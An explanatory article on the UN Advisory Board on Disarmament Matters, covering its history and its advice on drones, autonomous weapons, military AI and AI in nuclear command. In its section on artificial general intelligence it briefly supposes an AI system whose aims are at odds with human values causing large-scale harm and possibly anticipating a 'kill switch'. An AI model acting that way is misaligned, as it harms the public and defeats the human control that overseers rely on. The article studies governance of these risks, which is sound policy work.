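# The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters and Artificial Intelligence

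## What the Board is and how it works

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is a panel of fifteen experts who advise the UN Secretary-General on arms control and disarmament. The Secretary-General chooses them from all regions of the world. They meet twice a year for three days, once in Geneva and once in New York, to discuss a subject the Secretary-General assigns. Governments learn of their recommendations from a yearly report to the General Assembly. Since 2013, the subjects have included autonomous weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence more than once.

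The Board works alongside three other UN bodies. In the First Committee of the General Assembly, all member states debate disarmament and international security and act on draft resolutions before these go to the full Assembly. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the UN Secretariat's disarmament department and supplies the Board's secretary. It dates from 1982 and took its present name in 2007, according to *United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)*, a profile by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute in Geneva, and the Board's members also serve as its trustees. The Board is separate from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a UN panel whose 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, contributed to an agreement among states on digital technology.

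### Origins and mandate

In 1978 the General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament (numbered in UN documents as the tenth special session, which counts those on all subjects). In paragraph 124 of the session's Final Document, states asked the Secretary-General to set up a board of "eminent persons, selected on the basis of their personal expertise". The United Nations' *Advisory Board on Disarmament Studies* (1982), a note from the Secretary-General to the Assembly, quotes the paragraph. The board was to advise only on the disarmament studies that the UN commissioned and on a programme for them.

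The first board was called the Advisory Board on Disarmament Studies. It had thirty members, including serving and former foreign ministers, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on disarmament studies*, and Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, chaired it. It met seven times between the autumn of 1978 and the autumn of 1981. In these years the Board gave its most lasting advice, on how to establish, run and finance an international institute for disarmament research. The Assembly had asked for this advice and endorsed the Board's proposals, which led to the creation of UNIDIR.

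The Board lost all its members at the end of 1981, when their terms ended together with that of the Secretary-General who had appointed them. States had planned to settle the Board's future at a second special session in 1982 but never got to it. By that October, according to the Secretary-General's note, the Board existed "in principle but has no members at present". The Assembly asked him to revive it that December, in resolution 37/99 K. Under resolution 38/183 O of 20 December 1983, the Secretary-General reports to the Assembly each year on the Board's activities. Most of what outsiders know about the Board comes from those reports.

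The Board's name changed somewhat later. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1983) still lists "Disarmament Studies" on the Assembly's agenda, while the *Report of the First Committee* (1989) lists "Disarmament Matters".

The Board's 1982 mandate listed advice on UN studies first and advice on other disarmament questions last, and allowed the latter only "at the specific invitation of the Secretary-General". Members had been doing broader work for more than a decade when France proposed in 1999 to bring the text into line with practice. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1999) records that the committee adopted the French draft without a vote. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as decision 54/418, which still applies.

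The Board's mandate now has three parts, according to the Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*. The Board advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament, including UN studies and research. It serves as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees. It also advises on the UN Disarmament Information Programme, a comparatively small task. In 2012, members considered whether the mandate needed updating because of this last task, and decided to leave the mandate unchanged.

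### One topic through the cycle

The Secretary-General set confidence-building measures as the Board's current topic, for 2026 and 2027. These are steps that lower the risk of states misreading each other, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information. Members can propose topics, and before the choice they had suggested five, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-State actors and the UN's disarmament machinery, but not confidence-building. In 2013, by contrast, the Secretary-General put emerging technologies on the agenda after members had been asking for some time to discuss them.

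The first session on the new topic took place in Geneva from 14 to 16 January 2026. Members open such discussions with what the UN calls "food-for-thought" papers or presentations. Five members did so during the year, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). Among them, Karim Haggag, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covered nuclear confidence-building in North-East Asia and the Middle East, and Hawa Ahmed Youssouf, a former minister in Djibouti, covered Africa.

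Outside experts also brief the members. In 2026 they came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Organization of American States, several research institutes, and the two UN bodies closest to the Board, the Office for Disarmament Affairs and UNIDIR. Michael Spies of the Office for Disarmament Affairs gave the overview of the field, as he had done for emerging technologies in 2013. Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, which the Board oversees, spoke about AI. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar from Singapore who had been a Board member in 2013, also gave a briefing.

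The second session followed in New York from 24 to 26 June. The Board usually meets in Geneva first, but in 2012 and 2013 it met first in New York. The members met as UNIDIR's trustees the day before each session. At the June session they settled on five areas of focus. The Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly, dated 21 July, falls under an agenda item on carrying out the decisions of the 1978 special session, an item the Assembly has in the past allocated to the First Committee. The report is interim because 2026 is only the first half of the programme. The Board meets again in Geneva from 13 to 15 January 2027 and plans to finish its recommendations in New York that June.

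Such long programmes are fairly new. In a single session in 2001 the Board took up four subjects, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2001), and in 2013 it still had two for the year. Since 2022 it has given two years to each topic:

- Military spending, in 2022–2023. The Secretary-General asked what could replace the stockpiling of weapons, how states could build security on cooperation, and how to encourage new thinking about military budgets.
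- Science and technology, in 2024–2025. The members looked ahead to 2045, the UN's hundredth year.
- Confidence-building measures, in 2026–2027.

A two-year programme gives the Board time for more briefings and for reconsidering its views. It also means that a subject that isn't chosen has to wait or be covered as part of another, as AI is now. The members evidently expected this, because their last recommendation of 2025 was that the Secretary-General have them return to the military uses of new technologies in a future programme.

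After each session, the chair sends the Secretary-General a private report. The published report is the Secretary-General's own, and it usually attributes disagreements to "some members" or "several members", so readers can tell that the Board was divided but seldom who held which view. The members do not have to agree. When they reviewed their methods in 2012, they concluded that consensus was welcome but should not keep new ideas from reaching the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2012).

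### What the advice can do

The Board's recommendations bind nobody. The Secretary-General may ignore them, and so may states.

The Board's recommendations have shifted from the Secretary-General towards member states. All nine recommendations in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013) called on the Secretary-General to act. Of the seventeen in the 2025 report of the same title, three address the Secretary-General and fourteen address member states. A Secretary-General can make a speech, commission a study or invite people to a meeting without waiting for governments to agree, but states themselves must decide whether to review new weapons or adopt a treaty. The newer recommendations therefore call for more, and from parties that the Board does not formally advise and that are not obliged to respond.

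Former members describe cases of both kinds in UNODA's *Celebrating 45 years of the Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2023). Kate Dewes, a peace educator from New Zealand, wrote a paper for the Board in February 2008 that urged Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to speak out for nuclear disarmament. That October he published a five-point plan that called for negotiations on a convention against nuclear weapons, and the next year, by her account, he acted on her suggestion of a group of "Friends of the Plan". This is one participant's memory, and Ban may have had other reasons. But the Board is well placed to bring about this sort of action, because it required a decision by only one person, and he had asked for advice.

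The Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where states negotiate disarmament treaties, had been deadlocked for years when UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the Board for ideas after a high-level meeting in 2010. The members worked on the question in 2011 and 2012 and concluded that the obstacle was a lack of political will, which technical fixes would not solve. Carlo Trezza, an Italian diplomat who had chaired the Board in 2010, wrote in 2023 that this was regrettably still true.

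### Who sits on the Board

The Board had thirty members in its early years and twenty-three by 2003, according to the Acronym Institute's *Report by the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, September 25* (2003). It now has fifteen, plus the director of UNIDIR, who is a member by virtue of that office. All of them serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments.

In 2013, the Board's fifteen members included Anita Friedt, a senior official for nuclear policy at the US State Department, and Vladimir Yermakov, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry. Wu Haitao was China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, and Choi Sung-joo was South Korea's ambassador for international security affairs. The Board also included professors and researchers such as Togzhan Kassenova of the Carnegie Endowment, who had joined at 33 as the youngest member in its history.

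By 2025, serving government officials had become rare on the Board, though its chair, Shorna-Kay Richards, was Jamaica's ambassador to Japan. No member's title in the 2026 list is a current government post.

Seven of the fifteen members of 2025 stayed on in 2026:

- D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired ambassador who once represented India at the Conference on Disarmament, and who now chairs the Board
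- Thompson Chengeta, professor of law and AI technologies at Liverpool John Moores University
- Anton Khlopkov, director of the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow
- Federica Mogherini, formerly the European Union's foreign policy chief
- Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment
- Patryk Pawlak of the European University Institute
- Carolina Ricardo, who heads the Sou da Paz Institute in São Paulo

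New members took the other eight seats. The January edition of UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) listed only fourteen members; the fifteenth, former Mexican foreign secretary Patricia Espinosa Cantellano, had joined by June. The newcomers include Heather Williams, who runs a project on nuclear issues at a Washington think tank, and Nicholas Ritchie, a professor of international security at York. Ritchie's paper for the Board dealt with the risks of large systems in which people and technology depend on each other.

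Chengeta is the only one of the fifteen members with AI in his title, and he also brought the Board the findings of an international commission on military AI. The Board is strong on law, diplomacy and nuclear policy, but no member is listed as a computer scientist or engineer, so it gets much of its technical knowledge from briefings. During the programme on science and technology, for instance, it heard from Yi Zeng, who directs an AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

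Two former members thought the Board was less independent when more of its members were serving officials. Olga Pellicer, a Mexican diplomat and scholar who chaired it in 2011, recalled that quite a few of her colleagues also represented their countries at the Conference on Disarmament, and that the paralysis there spread to the Board. She welcomed the end of that practice because it let members speak more freely. Dewes remembered that ambassadors from nuclear-armed states and their allies often dominated the discussion with their governments' positions, and that reports sometimes contained only what every member could accept. Their criticism is more credible because both were writing in an anniversary volume from the Office for Disarmament Affairs, where gratuitous complaint would be unlikely.

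Nobuyasu Abe of Japan, who was an ambassador when he was appointed, found that he could talk frankly in the Board about matters on which he otherwise had to follow his government's position. Members still disagreed after the Board became more academic. Eghosa Osaghae, a Nigerian political scientist who joined in 2022, reported that the war in Ukraine made the debates on military spending more heated. Nationality still matters in choosing members. In 2012 some Board members questioned whether people from all five permanent members of the Security Council needed to be there at all times. All five countries appear in the June edition of UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

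This probably reduces the Board's access to governments. An official like Friedt or Wu could take an idea directly to their ministry, and could warn other Board members that a proposal had no chance there. Professors mostly cannot do this. In 2012 the members asked for a balance between government and non-government people, so they presumably saw some value in having both. In 2026 the Board relies for its connections on former officials such as Varma, Mogherini and Espinosa, who know how governments work and whom to call but no longer take part in the decisions.

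## Advice on autonomous weapons and AI, 2013 to 2019

The Board first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when most public argument about new weapons concerned armed drones. Those drones had pilots on the ground who watched through cameras and decided when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Board advised on such weapons in 2013 and 2014, and on AI and other new technologies in 2017 and 2018. During these years, states began talks on autonomous weapons, and a new Secretary-General published a disarmament plan that covered them. It is hard to establish how much the Board influenced the talks or the plan, though the dates provide some evidence.

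### From drones to autonomous weapons

Members mostly discussed drones at the Board's first session of 2013, according to the United Nations report on the year's work, A/68/206. They lacked a clear definition of drones, and some found "emerging technologies" too broad a topic without more guidance. They disagreed on whether to examine the drones already in use or the autonomous ones that might follow, and on whether drones differed in any important way from aircraft with a pilot on board. One view was that drones raised no arms control issue, and that the real problem was governments using them on foreign territory against other states and their citizens. Some members wanted a UN study of the humanitarian side of armed drones, while others were wary of addressing human rights.

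The Board set up a subgroup to prepare the next session. Its moderator was Fred Tanner, the ambassador who directed the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In June Nils Melzer, from the same centre, briefed the members on the law of drones and autonomous weapons together. The Board now sorted the technology into three classes, according to what is left for a person to do:

- Human in the loop: a person controls the system, which can carry out by itself the tasks delegated to it.
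- Human on the loop: the system can run the targeting process by itself, while a person supervises in real time and can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the system searches for, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human control.

The armed drones of 2013 belonged in the first class, and the members agreed that nothing in their design made them indiscriminate. People worried about how governments used them, above all for targeted killing. International humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep civilian harm proportionate, already governed the pilot's decision to fire. The members therefore treated drones mainly as a matter of respecting existing law.

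The members thought the fault in fully autonomous weapons might lie in the design. If a machine cannot tell a civilian from a fighter, better orders to its operator will not fix the problem, and states may have to restrict the weapon itself, which would be disarmament in the ordinary sense. They also asked if there were ethical limits to letting a robot decide whether a person lives or dies. They noted that states already had a duty to check whether new weapons were lawful, and that humanitarian law had coped well with new challenges in recent years. But they accepted that these technologies might bring completely new kinds of challenges.

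The distinction between use and design is useful, but the three classes support it less firmly than they seem to. Some weapons in service could already attack fully autonomously, as Article 36 (2013), a disarmament group, told the Board that June, but states had chosen to keep a person in or on the loop. Such a weapon changes class when its operator changes the setting. The middle class is also weak because a person who has two seconds to override a machine may not really be supervising it. The Board half conceded this when it wrote that these systems remained only "theoretically" under human supervision.

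Members differed on how far restrictions should go. One opinion was that states should prohibit technologies not yet developed for military purposes rather than only limit their spread. Some members cited the bans on blinding lasers and on placing certain weapons in space as good examples. Several members probably favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, but the Board as a whole did not recommend one.

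### The recommendations of 2013

The Board made four recommendations on new technologies to the Secretary-General:

- He should take up the security implications of new technologies. In particular he should stress the possible dangers of weapons "whose course of action is determined by machine algorithms" and encourage transparency about them, while acknowledging what new technologies can do for peace.
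- He should urge states to respect humanitarian law, human rights and their disarmament commitments.
- He should consider commissioning a comprehensive study of increasingly autonomous weapons, including legal and ethical limits on their development, spread and use.
- On the basis of that study, he should promote work in an existing forum, such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, or in a new intergovernmental dialogue within the UN. The result could be a code of conduct, a road map or some other tool.

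The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched that April, wanted much more. Maya Brehm of Article 36 spoke for it on 28 June, the last day of the session. She called for national moratoria as a first step, and then for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. Her main objection was that letting a machine decide to kill crossed a moral line. She also argued that machines lack the grasp of context and of other people's intentions that humanitarian law requires of soldiers, and that after an unlawful attack it might be impossible to say whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was answerable. She warned of an arms race, and of complex algorithms that might interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict.

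She called for "meaningful human control", by which she meant that a person must take an active part in every individual attack and have enough time to think about the target, its context and the likely effects. This strict definition would exclude many systems in the Board's middle category.

The Board's advice overlaps with the briefing in three areas: the study, the Convention and transparency. The Board did not recommend a moratorium, a ban or a requirement of human control. The overlap is weak evidence that the campaigners persuaded the Board, because Brehm spoke on the final morning, after the subgroup had already exchanged views between sessions. The Board and the campaigners were probably both drawing on ideas already circulating that spring.

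### How the talks began

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention agreed by consensus to discuss autonomous weapons the following year, and UN officials gave the Board some of the credit. Ban Ki-moon told the members in March 2014, "I took your advice", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Advisory Board on Disarmament It Has Two Pressing Issues*. He was referring to his message urging the parties to look at all aspects of the issue, which a United Nations press release dates to 14 November. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General* (2014) reports that Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, thanked the members for their "big impact". The Board wrote in its 2014 report that its recommendation had been accepted.

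These are thanks from officials to their own advisers, so they should be read with some caution. The order of events is more informative. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, devoted his April 2013 report to the United Nations to "lethal autonomous robotics" and called for national moratoria and a high-level panel. The Human Rights Council debated the report in May, and Article 36 told the Board the next month that several states had suggested during the debate that the weapons be discussed under the Convention. France then led efforts to put the subject on the Convention's programme for 2014, according to JURIST's *UN concludes first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014). That autumn 35 states raised it in the First Committee, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* (2017).

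So using the Convention was already under public discussion before the Board recommended it. However, Ban himself linked his message to the Board's advice, and there is no strong reason to doubt him. The Board probably helped win the Secretary-General's public support for a proposal that governments were already making and would probably have adopted anyway.

Ban singled out the comprehensive study as the most important recommendation, but he cited a message to governments as proof that he had taken the advice. That March, the campaigners did not know whether anyone would carry out the study now that states had agreed to hold talks. UNIDIR began its own project on autonomous weapons in 2014.

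The United Nations report on the Board's work in 2014, A/69/208, wrongly dates the first talks to March 2014. The Convention's experts met from 13 to 16 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW 2014 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons*. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) calls that meeting "the very first step". In March, Ban had welcomed it as an upcoming meeting. The Board may have been thinking of a meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross held from 26 to 28 March. Government experts from 21 states attended, according to the ICRC's *Expert Meeting*, but it was not part of the Convention's work.

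Brehm returned in July 2014 to brief the Board on the May talks. In her *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (Brehm, 2014), she reported that five countries had called for a ban. No state said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their advantages. Most of the states that spoke, including Britain, France and Germany, stressed human control over decisions to attack. Brehm wanted four weeks of talks the next year instead of four days, and wanted the Human Rights Council to keep the subject on its agenda too.

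The Board was more cautious. Members said the talks should continue and states should settle first steps, such as definitions, before going further. None of its four recommendations that year was specifically about autonomous weapons.

### The drone study

In 2014 the Board returned to drones and recommended that the Secretary-General commission the kind of study that had divided it a year earlier. The study would examine how armed drones differ from civilian ones and how humanitarian law should apply to strikes. It would also consider more openness about targeted strikes, as a confidence-building measure, and ways to hold governments to account for strikes away from active battlefields. The Board suggested that the study also cover other emerging technologies, including those used in outer space.

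The Secretary-General acted on this advice. In 2015 the Office for Disarmament Affairs published a *Study on Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, whose subtitle cites the Board's recommendation. The link between advice and result is much clearer here than it is for the Convention, since a study needed no agreement among governments.

No rules followed, and by 2019 the Board saw a "current lack of interest" among states in regulating armed drones, according to that year's UN report (A/74/247). The Board suggested working through existing controls on arms exports, including the Arms Trade Treaty, so that states would share information on how they transfer, hold and use these drones.

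### Thirteen years of talks

The Convention's parties held an informal meeting on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In December 2016 they created a group of governmental experts, open to all parties, and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). The group agreed on guiding principles, which the parties annexed to their own report in November 2019 (United Nations catalogue, 2019). In 2022 the group was still meeting for ten days a year (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022).

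In 2013 the Board called for prompt action because the technology was developing fast and unpredictably. The same report recommended a "consensus-oriented approach", which is hard to combine with prompt action because a single government can delay the others. As early as July 2014, Brehm warned that even a second year of talks depended on nobody objecting.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons and to report to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

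### AI as a topic of its own

In 2015 and 2016 the Board discussed other subjects, including non-State actors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI first appeared on its agenda as a separate topic in January 2017, the month António Guterres became Secretary-General. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs described the topic as "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on international security". The other two topics that year were cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and disarmament education. The chair, Trevor Findlay, had been on the Board since the 2013 debate on drones.

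Kim (2017) reported for the Office for Disarmament Affairs that the members welcomed the new topic at the Geneva session. They thought AI might have "a revolutionary effect on international security", both as an enormous benefit and as a threat. They said that humanitarian law should prevail at all times, however AI was used in war, and that states should also take human rights law into account. PIR Center (2017), a Moscow institute whose adviser Vladimir Orlov took part, published a comment that such "frontier" questions were moving from the edge to the centre of the Secretary-General's attention.

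This advice is thin. Few governments would openly deny that the law of war applies to AI, and the hard question is what the law requires of a commander who relies on software that nobody can fully predict. The statement is closer to the Board's 2013 position on drones, that existing law should govern their use, than to its suggestion that the design of some autonomous weapons might call for disarmament. It came from the first of the year's two sessions. The members discussed AI again in New York at the end of June, before the Secretary-General reported to the General Assembly on 21 July in A/72/185.

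The UN's leadership voiced its own concerns about autonomous weapons before the Board had finished its recommendations. Izumi Nakamitsu, who became the UN's disarmament chief in May 2017, wrote to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that month on Guterres's behalf. On 7 June she set out the UN's "fundamental concerns" about these weapons at a conference on AI in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017).

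The Board's discussion of AI seems to have left little impression outside the UN. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a later paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reviews the forums where states might discuss the subject. It mentions calls for the Board to give its opinion, and adds that the Board's recommendations are "unlikely to carry much weight".

### The Agenda for Disarmament

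According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Guterres gave the Board two topics for 2018. One was his strategic priorities on disarmament, and the other was current developments in science and technology and their potential impact on security and disarmament. He was already due to give the General Assembly a report on the second topic, according to an account by IISD (2018), a sustainable development institute, of a speech he gave in New York on 23 March. In the same speech, he said he intended to launch a disarmament initiative that would consider the "weapons of the future".

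He launched it at the University of Geneva on 24 May 2018 (IISD, 2018). The Board had met in January and did not meet again until 27 June (United Nations, 2018), so only the January session could have shaped the document. Any advice the Board gave in June, and anything that reached the General Assembly that summer in report A/73/259, came too late.

The plan, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), is usually called the Agenda for Disarmament. It has one part on weapons of mass destruction, one on conventional weapons and one on new technologies, titled "Disarmament for future generations". In this last part, Guterres made two promises that bear on AI. He would work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation, and he would support states in drawing up new measures, whether political or legally binding, to ensure that humans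 always remain in control of the use of force.

The second promise went beyond anything the Board had recommended in 2013 or 2014, and its language came from elsewhere. Human control was the campaigners' central demand when they addressed the Board in 2013, and according to Brehm, it was the main point of common ground among governments at the Convention by May 2014. Guterres could have taken the language from the campaigners, the governments or his own officials.

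The Secretary-General consulted the Board on his priorities four months before he published them. The chair's private report after the January session may have influenced his choice of themes, but general interest in new weapons was by then too widespread at the UN to be attributed to one panel of advisers.

Guterres also wrote in the Agenda that the Board could play a more active part in disarmament deliberations and negotiations by using its mandate to propose studies. The drone study was a good precedent for this. The PIR Center's *UN Secretary-General will strengthen the strategic role of his Advisory Board* (2018) quotes the Agenda passage in Russian.

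In 2019 the members said that the Agenda should be a core area of their future work, and offered to write opinion pieces and give presentations in support of it. One member, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Gill, had chaired the Convention's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 he was on leave from the Board and working temporarily in the UN Secretariat.

The 2019 report contains little about AI. The Board's topics that year were rivalry among the major powers and harm to civilians in war. Members thought disarmament efforts should take full account of new technologies, "including in the domains of cyberspace, outer space and artificial intelligence". Their most concrete idea was for Nakamitsu to start expert studies and seminars, where military officials from rival countries could talk informally about reducing nuclear risks. The results could feed into intergovernmental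 expert groups on new technologies and strategic stability. Members proposed the Korean Peninsula, outer space and biotechnology as topics for 2020.

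## Advice on military AI and nuclear risk since 2020

The Board made recommendations on nuclear disarmament and arms control in 2020 and 2021, and studied military spending in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it returned to new technologies, starting a two-year exercise that looked ahead to 2045 and produced seventeen recommendations. By then the General Assembly had begun to discuss military AI, and the United States soon opposed some of the Board's advice.

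### The New Agenda for Peace

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate other autonomous weapons. States will almost certainly miss that deadline, because in November 2026 they gave experts two more years to draw up rules. Guterres also asked states to develop norms, rules and principles for military AI in general through a multilateral process.

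According to the United Nations report on the Board's work in 2023, the timing of its study of military spending allowed it to contribute to the brief. The report does not link the Board to the proposals on autonomous weapons or AI. Members looked at AI mainly as one cause of rising military budgets, and they worried that the pursuit of AI and hypersonic weapons might set off something like an arms race. They considered whether states could favour defensive systems instead, but found the line between defence and attack too blurred, since much depends on how an army uses a system.

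The Board itself suggested that year that states work out confidence-building measures for AI, as for outer space, cyberspace and the life sciences. It also wanted the Security Council to request and debate a yearly review of these technologies, so that states might agree on rules early. This was optimistic, since the Council's permanent members include the leading military powers. The Board did not repeat the idea in 2025. Members also proposed the military uses of AI as a possible next topic, but Guterres gave them science and technology as a whole.

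### The foresight exercise

In a video message to the Board's June 2024 session, Guterres listed the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems among his worries and called the Board's work vital to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders that September (United Nations, *Urging Responsible, Peaceful Use of Science, Technology, Secretary-General Welcomes Advisory Board*). The Board was only halfway through its work by then, so the summit could draw on its first findings but not on its recommendations.

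Members used a method called the futures wheel, which UNIDIR and the Office for Disarmament Affairs had adapted for them. A group puts a trend in the centre of a diagram and its likely direct effects in a ring around it. The group then adds a second ring for what those effects would cause, and continues to a third ring or beyond. Finally, it looks for measures that would encourage the good effects and limit the bad ones.

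The chain below is an illustration. It joins findings from the 2024 United Nations report and is not one of the Board's own wheels:

- Trend: a state builds AI into its nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of attack and carry decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.
- First ring: these systems act faster than people can follow, and leaders have less time to decide.
- Second ring: in a crisis, leaders misjudge what the other side is doing.
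- Third ring: states feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons first, and the conflict escalates out of control.

Members also worried about two problems that would make the second ring more likely. An enemy might corrupt the data a system relies on, which specialists call data poisoning. A system might also be a "black box", whose operators cannot see how it reached a conclusion.

A chain like this shows what could happen, but the method does not measure how likely it is. If each of the three steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen one time in eight. That would be far too high for a nuclear war, so the Board had good reason to take it seriously. The same trend can also have benefits. Anton Khlopkov, a Board member from Moscow, pointed out that AI could improve early warning. If it identified a false alarm sooner, leaders would have more time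 to decide.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. Software that sorts satellite data poses different risks from software that recommends a launch, but the Board mostly does not distinguish between such uses in its warnings about AI in nuclear command.

The Board concluded in 2025 that human involvement and control in nuclear decisions would remain essential until states eliminated nuclear weapons, but none of its seventeen recommendations mentions nuclear weapons. That December, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution has little support among the governments that would have to carry it out. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and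 North Korea voted against it, and only China, India and Pakistan did not. The governments that opposed it do not necessarily favor automation, because they may have objected to other parts of the text or to the UN taking up the subject.

### Convergence

The Board uses the word convergence for the combination of new technologies with one another or with existing weapons. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, now its chair, argued in a paper for the 2024 discussions that states needed to analyse how technologies interact as well as examining each one. The Board's final report, which the United Nations published in July 2025, names four convergences of concern:

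- AI and autonomous weapon systems
- AI, information and communications technology, and outer space
- AI and the life sciences
- AI and information and communications technology in nuclear weapon systems

One reason to look at combinations of technologies is that states have discussed autonomous weapons, cyber security and outer space in three separate UN groups. It is not obvious which group should deal with a cyberattack on a satellite that supplies data to an AI targeting system. The Board called existing discussions of convergence fragmented and insufficient.

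The Board wrote at some length about nuclear weapons. On the life sciences, it mentioned synthetic pathogens and "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules, but said little about how AI would add to these dangers.

### Human control

In 2013 the Board did not recommend a requirement of human control. By 2025 it held that human control, agency and responsibility must remain central to weapons and the use of force. It warned that fully autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" could undermine international law and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. It also cited Guterres's view that international law should ban machines that can take lives without human control, but its recommendations do not ask states for one.

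In 2024 the Board discussed in more depth what control means. Yi Zeng, the AI researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told members that having a person in control does not always lead to a good outcome, for example when the machine gives that person more information than they can handle. Members added that people who depend on data from machines may become less willing and less able to take responsibility. They also discussed automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it enough.

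These are strong reasons to define the concept, and the Board agreed that it needed a definition. The Board said that law and ethics should guide the standard but did not propose one. As a result, a government that keeps one person at a screen and one that insists on real deliberation before every attack can both claim to follow the Board's advice.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or surpass people across most kinds of thinking. Unusually, the 2024 report attributes views on AGI to named members. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of the New START nuclear treaty, saw AGI as a pivotal concern. She argued that deterrence relies on each side being able to predict the other, and that AGI could make decisions less predictable. Jean-Marie Guéhenno of Columbia University thought AGI was still a long way off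 and worried more about the concentration of technological power in a few states and large companies.

In its final report, the Board warned of "unpredictable and potentially existential risks" but did not repeat Guéhenno's estimate. It said that a system that was poorly controlled, or had aims at odds with human values, could cause large-scale harm, such as disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm might fall on regions far from where the technology was created. The Board said the UN could bring scientists and companies together to explore safeguards before AGI became widespread, including "kill switches" to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour.

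The Board did not say who would hold such a switch or how it would work against a system that could anticipate its use, and it did not recommend the idea. In 2024, members had also thought that fear of AGI might give rival states a reason to cooperate.

### Uses for disarmament

The Board also wanted states to use AI for disarmament, and one of its seventeen recommendations asks them to invest in such technologies. Software could search satellite images for signs of military activity and help monitor nuclear arsenals. If the images were public, civil society groups could do some of this work. AI could also help armies keep track of their stockpiles so that weapons do not go missing, and robots could clear landmines.

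Better monitoring helps most when there is an agreement to monitor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, along with its provisions for inspections. Satellite images can still show activity at missile bases, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a bunker, and there is no longer an agreed limit to compare that number with.

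### The recommendations of 2025

Seven of the recommendations matter most for AI:

- Weapons reviews (2). States should check whether new weapons are lawful, as a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties, and share how they do it. This is harder for AI than for a rifle, because developers may update the software after the review.
- A framework instrument (5). Where states find gaps in the rules, they could examine a general agreement on new technologies. The Board's example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states add separate protocols on particular weapons. A similar agreement could let them settle general principles now and deal with specific technologies later.
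- Risk categories (7). States should seek a common way to classify the risks of new technologies. In 2024 members had discussed a matrix to help decide which technologies to monitor, regulate or prohibit.
- First Committee talks (8). States should hold structured discussions on military AI through the committee and address any gaps in the rules.
- Disarmament Commission principles (9). States should use the Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament, to draw up guiding principles on new technologies and their convergence.
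- A summit (14). The Secretary-General should consider holding a high-level meeting on the military uses of new technologies before 2030, alongside the General Assembly.
- Company codes (16). States should encourage technology companies to join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, and to adopt codes on the risks of military applications.

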